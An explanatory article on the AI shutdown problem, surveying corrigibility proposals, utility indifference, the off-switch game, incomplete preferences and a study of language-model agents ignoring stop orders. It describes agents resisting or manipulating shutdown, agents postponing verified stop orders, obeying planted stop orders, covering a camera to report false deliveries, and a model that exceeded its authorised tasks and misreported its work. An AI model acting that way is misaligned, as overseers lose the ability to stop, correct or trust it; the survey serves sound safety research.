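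An order to take the linen elsewhere creates the same conflict, because the robot judges every possible outcome by its current goal. Making the goal conditional on the ward's order doesn't fully remove the conflict. If a cancelled order counts as a failure, the robot gains by not hearing about the cancellation. If it counts as a success, the robot gains by persuading the ward to cancel, because it can then skip the drive.

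Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, and repairs or reports broken safety measures. For the narrower problem of a shutdown button, they list five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
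4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues aren't satisfied with penalising the agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, because the agent still gains by finding a kind of influence that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop it burning bread.

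### Utility indifference

A designer could give the robot its normal score if nobody presses the button, and c points for shutting down if somebody does. The usual route then has an expected score of 7 + 0.3c points. The detour still scores 9, and the robot scores c if it presses the button itself. If c is below about 6.7, the robot takes the detour to avoid the nurse. If c is above 10, it presses the button and makes no delivery.

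Any value in between works, but the range shrinks as the robot loses fewer points by manipulating. If the detour loses it only 0.1 points, c has to be between about 9.7 and 10. The right value also changes during the shift. If an urgent order makes the trip worth 30 points, a robot with c still set at 10 will avoid the nurse again.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed removing the agent's interest in the outcome. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator, but one that was indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to. Soares and colleagues examine a version that adds a correction to the shutdown score U_S. For an action a, the correction is

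f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

where U_N is the normal score. The first term pays the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second takes away what it expects to score by shutting down. The agent's expected total is then the same whether or not someone presses the button, so the robot compares 10 points for the usual route with 9 for the detour and takes the usual route. If the nurse does press the button, the correction is already fixed, and the robot can only add to its score by shutting down properly.

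This meets the first requirement, but the agent now acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it writes software for construction machinery, and the effort of including a working stop function would lower its score by 0.01 points. Leaving the function out might lower its score under U_S by 1,000 points if someone pressed the button. But the correction would add those points back, so the agent leaves the function out and fails the fourth requirement.

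The method also fails the third. In an example by Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that can't reach its own button could get the same effect by doing damage after every bad outcome, so that people shut it down.

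Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They are less hopeful about fixing the problem with the machinery, because the refund is central to the method. They also point out that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a task. A robot that has just unlocked a medicine cabinet should probably lock it again before shutting down, but letting it finish tasks first gives it a reason to find more of them.

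### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) make the agent unsure what people want. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the agent off. It tries to maximise the value to that person, so it can learn about its own goal from the person's decision.

Suppose the robot wants to move a trolley out of the corridor. It thinks there is an 80% chance that this is worth +10 to the staff and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, because someone may be using the equipment on the trolley. Its options are:

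- Act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for a person who always judges rightly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e. This is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. The robot tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the error rate is below |
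|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

An agent that is sure of its goal has nothing to learn from a person's decision about whether to switch it off. It gains nothing by waiting for that decision even if the person is a perfect judge, and it loses by waiting if the person might make a mistake. Its calculation would still favor bypassing the switch if it were wrong about the goal. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot has less incentive to allow a switch-off when it is too certain what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

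An agent is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But the agent decides who is unfit to stop it, and a capable agent might come to judge most adults unfit too. People can also make mistakes because they lack information. A nurse who can't see what the robot's sensors show may stop a good action even if she reasons perfectly. Telling her more doesn't necessarily solve this, since *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving either side more information can make the agent defer more or less.

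Making an agent as uncertain as possible about its goal can make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to choose a good action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available. Their model assumes that the agent can learn about its goal only from the person who can switch it off. An agent with another source of information might disable the switch, learn about its goal from that source and then decide for itself what to do.

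Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent is uncertain only about what its designer leaves open. Their example is an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know how. It would find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because their objection is to the designer's definition of the goal, which the agent never doubted.

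### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Thornley (2024) proved three theorems in *The shutdown problem* which suggest that the failures so far reflect a more general difficulty, not just faults of particular designs. According to the theorems, if an agent satisfies a few conditions that look harmless, it will in many cases try to keep people from pressing its button, or to get them to press it, and will accept a loss to do so.

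*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents theorems about when an agent would resist being shut down. They assume, among other things, that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z, and that it plans by working backwards from its later choices. Such an agent can block the shutdown button, leave it alone or press it, and each choice leads to a different mix of possible futures. It chooses the mix it prefers, so it blocks the button if it expects to achieve more by staying on. The theorems don't establish which preferences real agents have, and the conclusion that many would resist shutdown depends on the plausible assumption that they expect to do more good while running.

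Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of futures. It proposes training agents to lack a preference between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times. They would still have preferences when shutdown comes at the same time. For example, a delivery robot would rather make two deliveries than one before a shutdown at 10 o'clock, but would have no preference between making two deliveries before a shutdown at 10 and making six before a shutdown at noon.

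Lacking a preference between two options differs from being indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent, adding a small bonus to one option makes the agent prefer it. But a person who can't choose between two careers usually still can't choose when one of them offers an extra ten pounds a year. Similarly, an agent that lacks a preference about when it is shut down doesn't start to favour a later shutdown just because that would allow one more delivery.

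The agent must also act when it doesn't know when shutdown will come. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, shows that his condition, together with others, leads to a property he calls Neutrality+. The agent maximises expected value but ignores how its actions change the probabilities of different shutdown times. Suppose the robot can spend part of its first hour blocking access to its button:

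| | Deliveries if stopped after 1 hour | Deliveries if stopped after 3 hours | Actual chance of an early stop | Average with actual chances | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 2 | 6 | 50% | 4.0 | 4 |
| Block the button first | 1 | 5 | 5% | 4.8 | 3 |

An ordinary planner blocks the shutdown button because blocking it makes the longer shift more likely. An agent that gives both shutdown times a fixed equal weight has no such reason, and blocking the button would lose it a delivery whichever time it shuts down. Unlike an agent with utility indifference, it still plans for an early stop, so it has a reason to deliver the urgent medicine first.

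By the same reasoning, this agent has no reason to fix a loose wire on its shutdown button if the repair would take as long as one delivery. It also has no reason to avoid a useful action that blocks the button, such as parking in front of it to unload. The agent is neutral about shutdown, so it doesn't meet Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility, which includes repairing the button.

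Thornley's essay suggests training such agents by lowering the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses courses of the same length, so that it learns to vary between shorter and longer ones. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* argues that the resulting agent wouldn't spend resources on shifting the probability from one length to another. Researchers have tried this training in simple grid worlds. Random choice in a grid world doesn't show that a capable agent would be neutral about length, since it might vary its choices only where training had rewarded that. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game and with utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

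*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes making shutdown the agent's final goal. If such an agent escaped control and reached its own off button, it would shut itself down and do no further harm. The proposal deliberately gives up the third requirement of Soares and colleagues. The agent may manipulate people into shutting it down, for example by threatening damage, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is less serious than it appears.

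### How language-model agents respond to a stop message

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tested what current agents do when a stop message arrives in the middle of a task. They cut off recordings of agents at work at different points, added a stop message and had a language model continue from there. They used 50 recordings each of software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' sessions with a coding agent (SWE-chat). Seven language models, six messages and ten positions in each recording gave 63,000 planned trials.

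The messages were a plain request to stop, an order from a human overseer, a production emergency, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its text budget. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the message's digital signature, which would confirm that it came from the trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The rates, in per cent, were:

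| Language model | Software repairs | Command-line tasks | Developers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Another language model classified the reasons the agents gave for not complying. On command-line tasks, the agents called the message suspicious in 39% of the non-compliant replies and put the task first in another 22%. On software repairs, they gave no reason in more than half of these replies, and in 14% they argued that the work was nearly finished. Some agents treated the budget warning as a deadline. Kimi K3, for instance, wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

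The message about a cancelled task produced the least non-compliance from all three sources (between 0.3% and 1.1%). This fits the idea that a stop order creates a goal conflict, because cancelling the task removes the goal that stopping would frustrate. But the messages also differed in wording and urgency, so the result is only suggestive.

Agents sometimes didn't comply even after confirming the signature. In the developers' sessions, 61% of non-compliant replies came after the agent had confirmation that the order was genuine. In one of the software repairs, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished fix was "unsubmitted". But some of these cases were probably mistakes about the commands. In the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing in 18.5% of the non-compliant replies that had a recorded reason.

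In an earlier set of runs, the messages had no signature and the agent had no way to check them. Biyani and colleagues report that non-compliance on command-line tasks was then much higher, for example 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and 23.0% for Claude Fable 5. These figures aren't quite comparable with the first table. In the earlier runs, a reply that neither stopped nor continued the task counted as non-compliance, while in the main runs it didn't. The share of replies that actually stopped is a fairer comparison. The last column is from a further test, in which the researchers hid a false stop order in a file or query result that the agent read during its work:

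| Language model | Stopped, signed message | Stopped, unsigned message | Obeyed a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |

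Six of the seven language models stopped more often when they could check the signature. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped less often, and a fifth of its replies in the signed runs contained neither a decision nor any work. It may have had trouble following the more complicated procedure.

Biyani and colleagues conclude that when agents can't check messages, those that stop most readily for real ones also stop for false ones. This trade-off isn't inevitable, though. When the human overseer's order arrived in the ordinary way, unsigned, Claude Fable 5 failed to stop in only 4% of 50 trials, yet it obeyed just one of 32 planted orders with the same wording. It evidently took account of where the message appeared. A signature is still safer, because an attacker may find a better place to put a false order.

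ShutdownMod tests whether agents comply with a stop order, not whether they prevent one. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send the stop message would get a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which some language models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. Nothing was actually running in ShutdownMod, so an agent's choice to stop in its reply doesn't prove that a live agent would stay stopped. All the goals came from the prompt, and an agent pursuing a goal from its training might resist more. The agents may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two language-model judges rated the software repairs and command-line tasks as almost certainly evaluations, even before the stop message appeared.

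### Limiting how far an agent plans

An agent that gives little weight to future rewards has less to gain from avoiding shutdown. An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* states that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the shutdown button. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per shift and faces a 10% chance of permanent shutdown tonight. With a discount factor of 0.5 per shift, all its future shifts together are worth 1 point, so it would give up at most 0.1 points to remove the risk. With a factor of 0.9 it would give up at most 0.9 points, and with 0.99 at most 9.9, or about ten shifts' work.

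But a short horizon also makes an agent worse at its job, as with the planner that looked only two drives ahead and missed the trip home.

In MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a training method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, each action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that come later. Suppose a robot learns to turn a ward's camera to the wall, then report a delivery it hasn't made. The false report earns 10 points, and ordinary training also reinforces turning the camera because it led to those points. With MONA, turning the camera gets no credit unless the overseer approves of it. Driving towards the ward still gets credit before the delivery arrives, because the overseer approves of it.

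An agent trained with MONA misses any good strategy whose value the overseer can't see in advance. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that increase reward in a single step. An agent trained on approval learns to do what looks useful, which may differ from what is useful. When Oota and colleagues had a language model grade other agents' plans, the grades had almost no relation to success.

A person can also approve the whole plan before the agent carries it out. This applies the waiting option in the off-switch game to a plan, and like that option, it helps only if the person judges well enough. A nurse who approves "D-A-B-D" can't tell from it that the robot will knock over a vase between A and B. The agent also has to follow the approved plan, and in Oota and colleagues' tests, agents that had a plan only in their prompt often didn't follow it. If the program enforces the plan, every closed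 corridor requires a new approval or an approved alternative. The hospital then loses time whenever nobody is available to answer, and staff who approve forty small changes a day may stop reading them.

Cohen and colleagues went further in *Science* in 2024, arguing that no test can establish the safety of a sufficiently capable agent that plans over a long horizon. Such an agent may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and a test that gives it a real chance to misbehave may itself be dangerous. They proposed that governments ban developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability, and control the resources needed to make them. The proposal doesn't depend on solving the shutdown problem, but society would lose any benefits such agents could safely provide. Regulators would also have to decide which systems count, for example whether to include a language-model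 agent that pursues a long task one short step at a time without an explicit planning horizon.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra language model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also misreported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model sometimes used external tools or services when this could be unsafe. But it had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it persist through obstacles. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1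 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will keep the underlying model for later versions, look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.
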